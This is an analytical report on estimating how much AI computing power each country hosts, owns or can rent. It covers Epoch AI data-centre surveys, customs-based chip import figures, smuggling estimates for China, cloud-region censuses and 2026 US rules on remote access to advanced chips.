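Epoch AI calculates its coverage by dividing the compute at surveyed sites by a world total it derives from chip sales, so dividing the surveyed compute by the stated coverage should recover that total. For July, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed compute. The March figures below come from *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June. The September figures combine the 13.9 million H100e in Globaia's copy of the data with the 44% coverage that Epoch AI announced that month.

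| Date (2026) | Compute at surveyed sites | Stated coverage | Implied world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 5.2 million H100e | 26% | 20 million H100e |
| July | 12 million H100e | 27% | 44 million H100e |
| September | 13.9 million H100e | 44% | 32 million H100e |

The world's stock cannot have shrunk by 12 million H100e over the summer, so one of these figures must be wrong. If the stock kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, it would have grown from 20 million at the end of March to about 28 million by mid-July and 33 million by mid-September. Only the September figure fits that growth. The 27% was most likely left over from the spring, when the survey was smaller. The 12 million H100e in July would have been 43% of a world total of 28 million, close to the coverage announced in September.

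An older total is easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's later figure of about 20 million for chips sold by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported just over 15 million in early January. A stock that triples in a year grows by about a third each quarter, so the two totals would roughly match if the January one counted only chips sold by the end of September 2025.

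All these totals are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates its coverage on 3 December 2026 at 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79%. If the September estimate was equally uncertain, the world total then could have been between 18 and 46 million H100e. The July figure falls within that range, although it is hard to reconcile with the estimates before and after it.

Growth in the surveyed total also overstates construction. In March, Epoch AI had recorded 5.2 million H100e. By September, it had found enough additional sites to bring its count for the start of April to about 9.1 million. Nearly 4 million H100e of the apparent increase since March was therefore compute that already existed by the start of April.

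### Plans and building counts

Some published rankings count planned data centres as operational. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, which continues the 2025 dataset, includes planned systems, labelled as planned. One of them, a rumoured Meta campus rated unlikely, would have 20 million H100e, as much as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Twelve of the largest planned entries total about 70 million H100e, and some of them overlap. The chart site Voronoi used Epoch AI's data to credit ten countries with a combined 79 million H100e, which is plausible only if the total includes planned systems.

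A similar mistake probably put France second in the world for AI chips in TRG Datacenters' ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*. The ranking gives France more than 989,000 chips. It too relies mainly on Epoch AI's data, in which four French projects due in 2028 account for 920,000 planned chips.

Even careful records of planned data centres are a poor guide to installed compute, because the regional mix of proposals changes quickly. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) tracks proposals for data centres above 100 megawatts, for AI or other uses. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, but no comparable share of the world's chips left the region in those months.

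The number of data centres in a country is almost no guide to its AI capacity. *The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) ranks the United Kingdom second in the world with 602, and gives figures of 585 for Germany, 348 for India and 269 for Japan. The numbers come from a commercial directory in which operators list their own buildings, whatever their size. Many of the buildings rent space to banks, councils, email providers and video services, and Illingworth acknowledges that he can't separate those that run AI from the rest. The ranking is also doubtful, because the directory leaves out buildings that operators don't list. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, excluding smaller ones.

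Counting only AI facilities does not solve the problem, because a single site like Colossus 2 can have more computing power than dozens of small clusters. TRG Datacenters credits China with 230 AI clusters, more than any other country, but China had only 15% of the performance in the 2025 dataset.

### Why the largest sites are so American

In July 2026 *Week Ending* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Payden & Rygel, gave a much higher figure for the American share. It said that the United States was home to 93% of global AI compute capacity and that American data centre capacity had more than tripled in a year. Its text names no dataset. *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a repost by the Australian investment company GSFM, keeps the chart's title but adds no source.

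The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI's survey of large sites. In Globaia's copy of the survey, compute at all sites grew 3.2-fold in the year to July 2026, which matches the tripling in the newsletter. The match isn't proof, because the world's total stock of compute was growing almost as fast. But a 93% share is plausible for a list of giant data centres and far too high for all AI chips, 72% of which are in the United States according to customs records.

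Part of the difference is real. American companies concentrate their chips in very large campuses, while a country that spreads its chips over many smaller sites can have a large stock that the survey mostly misses. Epoch AI chooses sites mainly by capacity and warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. It includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, which somewhat reduces the imbalance.

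The rest comes from what researchers can find out. Many American local governments post permits online, but rules elsewhere vary and Chinese substations are often hidden inside buildings. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. But secrecy is hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggested in 2025 that Chinese owners might have become more secretive, yet found no effect on its coverage.

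The survey misses a large share of Chinese compute. Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which opened in November 2026, together have about 214,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 and that this was roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The four sites therefore hold about a tenth of the compute China had a year earlier, whereas the survey covers nearly half of the world's compute.

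The survey also misses some American compute. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI can't assess them with its cooling model.

The shares of 93% and 72% can both be correct. Suppose the surveyed sites hold 44% of the world's compute and 93% of that is in the United States. These sites then contribute 41 percentage points to the American share of the world total. To reach 72%, the United States needs another 31 points from the remaining 56% of the world's compute. It would therefore hold about 55% of the compute outside the giant sites, which is still a majority but much less than its 93% share within them.

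If 93% of the 13.9 million H100e in the September survey was American, the surveyed US sites had about 60 times as much computing power as the four Chinese sites, far more than the roughly sevenfold gap between the two countries' total stocks. A survey of giant sites is useful for comparing the largest facilities and following their construction, but it gives only a lower bound on a country's total stock, and a very low one for China.

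## Estimating national compute from chip imports and production

A survey of giant sites misses chips in ordinary buildings, such as a small cluster in a rented hall, but trade data can cover both. Few countries make advanced accelerators, so nearly every country's stock has crossed a border, where customs officers recorded its value.

### From customs values to compute

An accelerator combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory that supply the data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the dies and memory in a step called advanced packaging, which Epoch AI tracks as one of three critical inputs to AI chips. According to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026), nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, and Epoch AI used this fact to trace where the chips went.

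The resulting dataset, *AI Chip Imports*, appeared in October 2026. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. In outline, a calculation of this kind runs:

compute acquired = (imports − re-exports) ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip + domestic production

Imports and re-exports are measured in dollars, so the compute estimate depends heavily on which chips the money bought. The table shows what $1 billion buys. The first two rows use the chip prices in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The third uses the largest alleged smuggling case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), in which $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s.

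| Purchase | Price per chip | Chips | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 12,500 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 H100e |
| Servers, half of the chips B200s | $31,000, server included | 32,000 | 56,000 H100e |

Mistaking one type of chip for another can change an estimate of national compute more than fourfold. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, but the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s.

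Domestic production matters mainly for China, because Huawei's Ascend chips are not imported as finished accelerators. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) combines analysts' reports to estimate that Ascends totaled 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The reports for 2025 differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000. The paper suggests that the low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Until recently Huawei bought logic dies from TSMC and memory from abroad, so an analyst also has to avoid counting the same accelerator twice, once as imported parts and once as a domestic product.

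### National shares

The shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China come from this dataset, and China's includes the chips it makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries together. If the same shares applied to the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, those countries would have had about 3.6 million, roughly twice the fleet OpenAI used at the time.

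The American share of AI compute is rising. Sun Media reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. (The article wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, but its cumulative shares match Epoch AI's own.) If about a third of the compute added since 2022 arrived in those six months, as the growth of chip sales suggests, the American share of the earlier compute was about 69%.

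Epoch AI had previously put the American share of frontier AI capacity at about 75% at the end of 2025, but that estimate covers a different set of chips. Comparing it with the later 72% would wrongly suggest that the United States was losing ground, when the trade data suggest it was gaining. Only the trade series is a fair guide to the trend.

### Counting chips or counting compute

China's share of chips is 18%, almost twice its share of compute, so an average chip in China does about half as much arithmetic as an average chip elsewhere.

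Sun Media attributes the difference to China's reliance on less powerful chip models and to export controls. By Epoch AI's conversions, an H20 is worth 0.15 H100e, Huawei's Ascend 910B about 0.35 and its 910C about 0.77. A B200 is worth about 2.5, or roughly seventeen H20s. A Chinese company could therefore buy more chips than an American rival and still have a small fraction of its computing power.

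American totals include many small chips too. In the last quarter of 2023, Google acquired about 388,000 of its TPU v5e chips, nearly as many as the 422,000 H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold, but the Nvidia chips had more than five times the compute. A country's chip count thus depends on its suppliers' design choices as well as its computing capacity.

H100-equivalents measure training capacity better than inference capacity because they count only peak eight-bit arithmetic. Running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. China's share of inference capacity may therefore differ from its 10% share of H100-equivalents.

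### Where trade records mislead

Customs product codes cannot separate GPUs or AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under the code for processors and controllers at $304 billion in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips that year were worth about $29 billion, less than a tenth as much, and many of them were shipped inside servers under another code. Broader groupings are even less useful. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* (2026) reports $3.8 trillion of exports of "AI-enabling goods" in 2025, several times what the world spends on AI chips and data centres.

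Analysts can use the average price per unit to estimate how much of a broad trade category consists of AI servers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, divided the value of servers recorded from Indonesia and Malaysia by their number and got averages of $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less. If they cost $10,000 and AI servers cost $450,000, an average of $350,000 would mean that AI servers made up 77% of the units and 99% of the value. The method works less well if some shipments consist of whole racks, since a few very expensive units could raise the average even when most units are ordinary servers.

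Some countries also re-export much of what they import. Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors and controllers in 2023, ahead of mainland China, because its traders re-export so much. Malaysia's imports are harder to interpret because it also has large data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, $1.87 billion would buy about 105,000 H100e. The Taiwanese figure alone is not enough to determine whether the machines stayed in Malaysia. If they left without a recorded re-export, the calculation wrongly counts their compute as Malaysia's.

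Company accounts can also mislead about where chips are. Nvidia booked $104 billion of its 2025 revenue through its Singapore subsidiary, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. At $25,000 per H100, that would buy over 4 million H100e, a fifth of everything chipmakers had sold worldwide. Singapore hosts far less than that. The subsidiary's revenue reflects where Nvidia sends its invoices, so customs records of physical goods are a better guide to where the chips are.

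A chip might leave Taiwan, be assembled into a server in a second country and reach a data centre in a third. An analyst who adds chip imports to server imports may count it twice, and one who counts only direct shipments from Taiwan may credit it to the country with the server factory.

Two countries' customs data can differ for the same shipment. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it shipped them. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan lists it under Malaysia and China lists it under Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this discrepancy would exist even if every shipment were legal and every declaration accurate.

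Import totals also include chips that are not yet installed, such as the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Those chips provide nearly a third as much compute as China had at the end of 2025, so estimates for China vary substantially depending on whether they include Hong Kong. Export licences are a worse measure. Crawford reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but nobody has published how many arrived.

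A running total of imports includes broken and retired chips, but they inflate the estimate only slightly because the stock has grown so fast. Nvidia and Google sold about 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2022 and 2023 combined, or 8% of the world total at the end of 2025. The A800s and H800s that Nvidia made for the Chinese market in those years amount to about 155,000 H100e, or 8% of China's total.

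### Unrecorded imports

Smuggling is a more serious source of error for China. One way to look for it is to compare both countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 each, or 180,000 at the prices in the largest smuggling case. That is substantial compared with the roughly 2 million H100e in China at the time.

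Juniewicz describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Some of the pattern could arise because exports are recorded by destination and imports by origin. If Malaysia ships a server to Hong Kong and the buyer sends it on to mainland China, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China may record an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. But the comparison misses anything that smugglers never declared to Chinese customs, so the true quantity could be larger or smaller.

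*Diversion and resale* estimates the total in two other ways. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. These come to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one of the two, a cloud company imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The case counts the remaining 50,000, which are unexplained and may not all have gone to China.

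The researchers then discounted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected cases. Their median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, which means multiplying by four. Their range is 10% to 80%, or multipliers from 10 down to 1.25. They based the median partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is little direct evidence for it. This side of the calculation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

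The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Journalists had reported dozens of dealers, and the researchers assumed there were between 38 and 150 in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives 75 dealers selling about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. The full model raises this total by allowing for a few very large dealers and for chips that bypass dealers. Its median estimate over both years is about 700,000 H100e.

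Combining the two estimates gave the median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is probably too narrow, because averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only to the extent that their errors are independent, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e, building on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the same work. Its count of smuggled chips, 466,000, is only 23% above ChinaTalk's 378,000, but its compute estimate is 47% higher because it assumes a larger share of newer models. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which could be either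 Epoch AI's chip count or ChinaTalk's total in H100e. The two imply quite different amounts of computing power.

The alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute China obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The table adds the smuggled chips to this stock and compares the result with a world total of 20 million H100e and an American share of 72%.

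| Smuggled chips | China's total | China's share of the world | Compute gap with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e | 7% | 10 |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.9 million H100e | 9% | 8 |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | 14% | 5 |

Uncertainty about smuggling alone can thus halve or double the compute gap between the two countries, and it can change which company appears to be China's main supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of China's AI compute by rated speed after official Nvidia exports paused. Official sales in 2025 came to 530,000 H100e for Huawei and about 76,000 for Nvidia's H20s. Adding the median estimate of 480,000 smuggled H100e for that year would put Nvidia slightly ahead.

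More chips have probably arrived since. Nanos and colleagues estimate the relevant trade in 2026 at no less than about $11 billion, which would buy around 620,000 H100e at the prices in the largest smuggling case. Some of that trade may be in ordinary servers or H200s that Washington had licensed. They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which would be 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e depending on the chips' efficiency. They base this partly on the fact that factories ship more GPUs than Nanos and colleagues can find in data centres outside China, but a chip missing from their count need not be in China. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, has private data that may close some of this gap, but outsiders can't check the data.

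### Comparison with sales and ownership

Sales figures offer another way to count chips. For Nvidia and AMD, You et al. divide revenue among products and then by price. AMD earned about $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. Had all of it come from the MI300X, which sold for $10,000 to $15,000, the company would have shipped between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. Every accelerator uses a known amount of memory and packaging, so Epoch AI can compare such results with the supply of those parts. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes this as a check on the sales model.

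Sales totals are worldwide and do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) divides them among companies and groups of customers, but chips may be located outside their owner's country. Five American hyperscalers own 71% of the world's compute, almost as much as the 72% located in the United States according to trade data. Other American companies also own chips, so the American-owned share must exceed the share located in the United States unless one of the estimates is off. Import and ownership figures should therefore differ for countries that host many foreign-owned chips.

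The estimates should agree more closely for China, where foreign companies own little AI compute. Sales records through 2025 show about 220,000 H100e of H20s, 155,000 of A800s and H800s, and 710,000 of Huawei chips. The total of 1.09 million H100e is close to the 1.2 million implied by the smuggling report, though it excludes chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers and chips bought before the export controls. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.9 million, compared with 2 million from taking 10% of 20 million.

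The match between the two methods is good evidence against a large error in the count of Nvidia chips, because Nvidia's accounts and customs declarations are separate records. It is much weaker evidence for the Huawei figure, because any estimate of Chinese production has to draw on the same few analysts. If Huawei made only 200,000 Ascends in 2025, they would equal at most about 155,000 H100e, and China's total would fall by a fifth under either method. Both methods also use the same conversion to H100e, so neither would reveal a chip that performs worse than its rating.

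Evidence from data centres is not fully independent of the sales figures either. Amazon does not disclose how many Trainium chips it has, so You and colleagues started from the 1.3 million Trainium2s that Epoch AI's own site survey found at two campuses. They judged that these were about half of the total, which they estimated at 2.5 million chips, or roughly 1.7 million H100e. For Amazon, comparing the site survey with the sales total therefore mostly tests the assumption that the two campuses hold half of its chips.

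## What rented and foreign-owned compute is worth to a state

Data centre surveys and customs records both measure the compute hosted in a state, but the state's developers may be able to train on less or more than that. Foreign companies may rent out the chips on its soil to customers elsewhere, and its developers can rent chips abroad over the internet.

### Four kinds of access

A state can have some control over compute through its territory, companies that own the chips, rental contracts, or the chip supply. The value of each kind of control changes when the states involved are in a dispute.

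| Kind of access | In ordinary times | In a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host can tax, inspect and regulate a site but has no right to train on it | The host can cut the power, bar foreign customers or seize the site |
| Ownership | The owner decides who uses the chips | The owner's government can give it orders, even about sites abroad, but the host controls the ground |
| Rental contract | The customer can train while the contract runs | The provider or its government can end access at short notice |
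| Control of chip supply | The supplier's government decides who may buy chips and on what conditions | It can stop new chips and spare parts, but delivered chips keep running |

Two governments may claim authority over the same data centre. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, wherever they act. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) call the company that operates a data centre a "jurisdictional hook" for its home government. The United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Whether such a claim gives a government control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the two states.

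### The Oxford census

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), made the first map of where developers can rent AI chips. They surveyed the public cloud, which is computing that a company rents to any customer on demand. Cloud providers divide their networks into regions, each a group of linked data centres named after a nearby city, and customers have to choose one. They used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to list every region that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offered in October 2023.

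For each region they recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100, and the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had at least one of the chips. The best chip on offer then determined a country's group:

| Group | Best chip | Countries | Examples |
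|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North (training) | A100 or H100 | 17, including the United States and China | Japan, India, the Netherlands |
| Compute South (running models) | V100 | 13 | Brazil, Malaysia, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Norway, Poland, most of Africa |

China had more cloud regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 to 22, but their chips were older. Eight American regions and one in the Netherlands were the only ones in the world to offer the H100. Only nine Chinese regions offered the older A100.

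Lehdonvirta and colleagues were mainly interested in regulation. A Compute North government could require an audit of a developer's data and methods before training starts in its territory, while a Compute South government could do little more than decide which finished models run there. These powers let a state influence other people's models but don't help it build its own.

The researchers also interviewed ten experts: five from research, two from policy and three from large cloud providers. None could or would say how many chips any region had. They agreed that the number varied widely and that some regions had so few chips that only a handful of customers could use them at once or train models of any size. They also expected American regions to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so counting chips would probably have made the American lead look larger.

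American export controls explain why China lacked the H100, but not why Brazil or Switzerland did. The interviews suggested two explanations. New chips may reach the American market first, in which case other countries will catch up. Or providers may prefer a few very large training sites, which they built near the first big AI developers. Customers elsewhere could send their training jobs to those sites with little loss of speed, so providers had no reason to build more. Distance matters more for running models, since a voice assistant becomes annoying if the server is too far away. This may be why the older V100s were spread more evenly.

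The American share of compute has grown since 2023, which fits the second explanation better. Japan, Britain and France are partial exceptions. Each offered A100s in as many regions as V100s, perhaps because some local customers cannot legally or politically send their data to the United States.

### Presence and quantity

The census counted a region with a few dozen A100s the same as one with tens of thousands. It also left out Google's TPUs and all private and government clusters. Finland, for example, fell into the Compute Desert because its one cloud region had no GPUs, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The census also found no A800 or H800 for rent anywhere, although Nvidia sold about 155,000 H100e of those chips to China in 2022 and 2023. Most of them were presumably in private clusters or not yet running.

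The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has since automated the count. According to the OECD's *AI compute*, software queries the providers' systems for each availability zone, a smaller unit than a region, and grades the zone by its best chip. The top grade, for chips suited to training, includes both the A100 and Nvidia's much faster B300. The data are more detailed and easier to update, but they still do not include the number of chips and do not yet cover Huawei, CoreWeave or Oracle.

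The method is still useful for finding where a university or start-up can rent a suitable chip nearby. But a country's grade provides almost no useful information to a frontier developer, which needs hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

### Location, provider and chip maker

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a 2025 follow-up to their earlier work, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separated three things that are often lumped together as "sovereignty": where the data centre is, which country's company runs it, and which country's company supplied the chips. They added the European providers Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud to the original six, and the nine together had about 70% of the world market.

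TechRepublic's *Global Divide* and other news reports repeated the follow-up's figure of 32 countries with AI data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training and nine have chips suited only to running models. The counts may differ because one included Hong Kong with China. Both cover only countries where the nine providers rent out AI chips, so other countries may also have some.

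The nine providers had 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. The table combines ITPro's location figures with provider figures from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (location) or Europe (providers) | 27 | 6 |

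American companies ran at least 61 AI regions abroad, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the 27 in the European Union. If sovereignty requires both a domestic site and a domestic provider, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualified. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so those European countries still depended on an American supplier. The survey left out smaller local providers, which may improve some countries' positions.

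The number of AI regions is a poor guide to total AI compute. The United States had 20% of the AI regions, about the same as the European Union, but it has 72% of the world's AI compute. China had 17% of the regions and has about 10% of the compute.

Changes in the number of regions with AI chips are also a poor measure of growth. China's count fell from 27 to 22 while its stock of compute was growing fast. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one such region in 2023, but by the follow-up Brazil was the only South American country with any. Providers may have retired their V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted.

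### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts their share in early 2024 at 63%. By the end of 2025 they had about 14 million H100e, while all other companies, universities and governments combined had about 6 million. The estimate is based on purchases, so it includes chips that the five had not yet installed.

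Richardson and colleagues studied who runs data centres outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, worth a combined $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, American companies operated 56% by value and companies from the host country operated 19%. The researchers could not identify the operators of another 25%, so the domestic share could be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The figures include projects that were only planned, and data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

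They then estimated how much of the world's AI data centre capacity might be within reach of American law. They took a market researcher's estimate that 54% of large data centre capacity is in the United States and added 56% of the remaining 46%, for a total of 80%. The 54% covers data centres of every kind, not only those used for AI. By customs-based estimates, 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, where American operators are rare. Adding 56% of the remaining 18% gives 82%. The two totals are close because a larger share at home leaves less abroad for American companies to run.

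In most states, growth in hosted compute may reflect where American companies find it convenient to build more than how much compute local developers can use.

### Whether a state can rent its way to the frontier

Two of the leading developers rent much of their compute. OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025 was $16.3 billion, and Anthropic is a tenant of Colossus 2. A frontier developer does not have to own its chips, and it has no technical need to be in the same country as them. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud computing exports.

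Price is no obstacle to renting compute for a single training run, since the rent for a flagship run, about $1 billion, is less than a sixth of the cost of building a large enough site. Renting is less attractive for the research fleet a developer needs all year. Renting 870,000 H100 equivalents, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, would cost about $15 billion a year at $1.95 per chip-hour. Building the same capacity would cost about $28 billion, so the rent would exceed the construction cost within two years, excluding electricity and staff. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which shortens that period.

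Availability is a harder problem. The 200,000 H100e for a flagship run were only 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but a developer needs them at the same time, in one place or a few nearby. Few providers have that much idle. Large sites take about two years to build, and Anthropic and OpenAI reserve capacity long before it is ready. A provider building for a single customer will normally want a commitment of several years. A newcomer is therefore least likely to get the cheapest option on paper, a three-month rental of a very large cluster.

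The main evidence that a state's developers can rent chips they are not allowed to buy comes from Chinese companies. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence for sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed this in guidance at the end of May 2026. But the controls applied to shipments of chips, not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies could rent restricted chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) describes one supplier, Megaspeed of Singapore, which served Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. China's 10% share of the world's compute excludes these rented chips, so it understates what Chinese developers could use.

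Developers that release their models for anyone to download can also leave much of the work of serving users to others. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) counts at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Companies that serve Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, must negotiate terms with Moonshot if their annual sales exceed $20 million. A state's developers can thus reach users and earn some money from them on chips they neither own nor rent, but they still need their own access to chips for research and training.

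American developers have reached the frontier using rented compute, and renting has helped Chinese developers stay closer to it than they otherwise would have. But the American companies rent mostly from domestic providers, and the US government has no reason to cut them off.

### Whether rented compute should count at all

A government can quickly restrict rented compute, as the United States did in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant amounts of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

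*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". Under American export rules, a chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000 and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. A flagship training run needs more than 250 times as many, so no Chinese developer could train a frontier model on rented chips and stay below the threshold.

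The rule is strong evidence that rented compute is insecure, but such compute can still be valuable. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, which is about as long as a flagship training run takes. A developer with its data and methods ready could finish a model in that time and keep using it after the rental ended, as long as it had its own copy. NZ Herald quotes Lehdonvirta comparing states that control compute with oil producers. Rented computing time can't be stored as oil can, but a trained model is a kind of reserve, although a developer that loses access to compute can't train the next one.

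The length of a project matters as much as the chance of a cut-off. Suppose a state judges that it has a 10% chance each year of losing its rented compute. A three-month run would then have a 97% chance of finishing before a cut-off, while a three-year research programme would have a 73% chance.

The annual risk varies widely between states and was always high for China. European governments used to worry mainly about where American companies stored their data, but Lawfare describes a newer fear that those companies might cut off European customers altogether. Providers have responded with "sovereign" cloud services, which give buyers more control over data and local operations. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed such services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and, according to CIO Dive, concluded that buyers would remain "structurally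 dependent" on the sellers. These services may reduce the risk of spying or a local outage, but providers cannot supply new chips if the US government forbids it.

Access to chips can also come with conditions that stop short of a cut-off. TechRepublic mentions an Emirati company that agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips. The November rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they or their suppliers file reports. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule may allow the amount of compute hosted in Malaysia to keep growing while making it harder for Malaysian companies to own any.

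Owning compute does not remove a state's dependence on foreign suppliers either. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, according to Bresnick, and Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify. A state can lose rented compute within months. If it owns its chips, it keeps them after losing access to new ones, but they lose most of their value over about two years because the world's stock grows about 2.6-fold a year. The state's share of world compute would fall to 38% of its original level after one year without deliveries and to 15% after two.

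### Taking over a foreign-owned site

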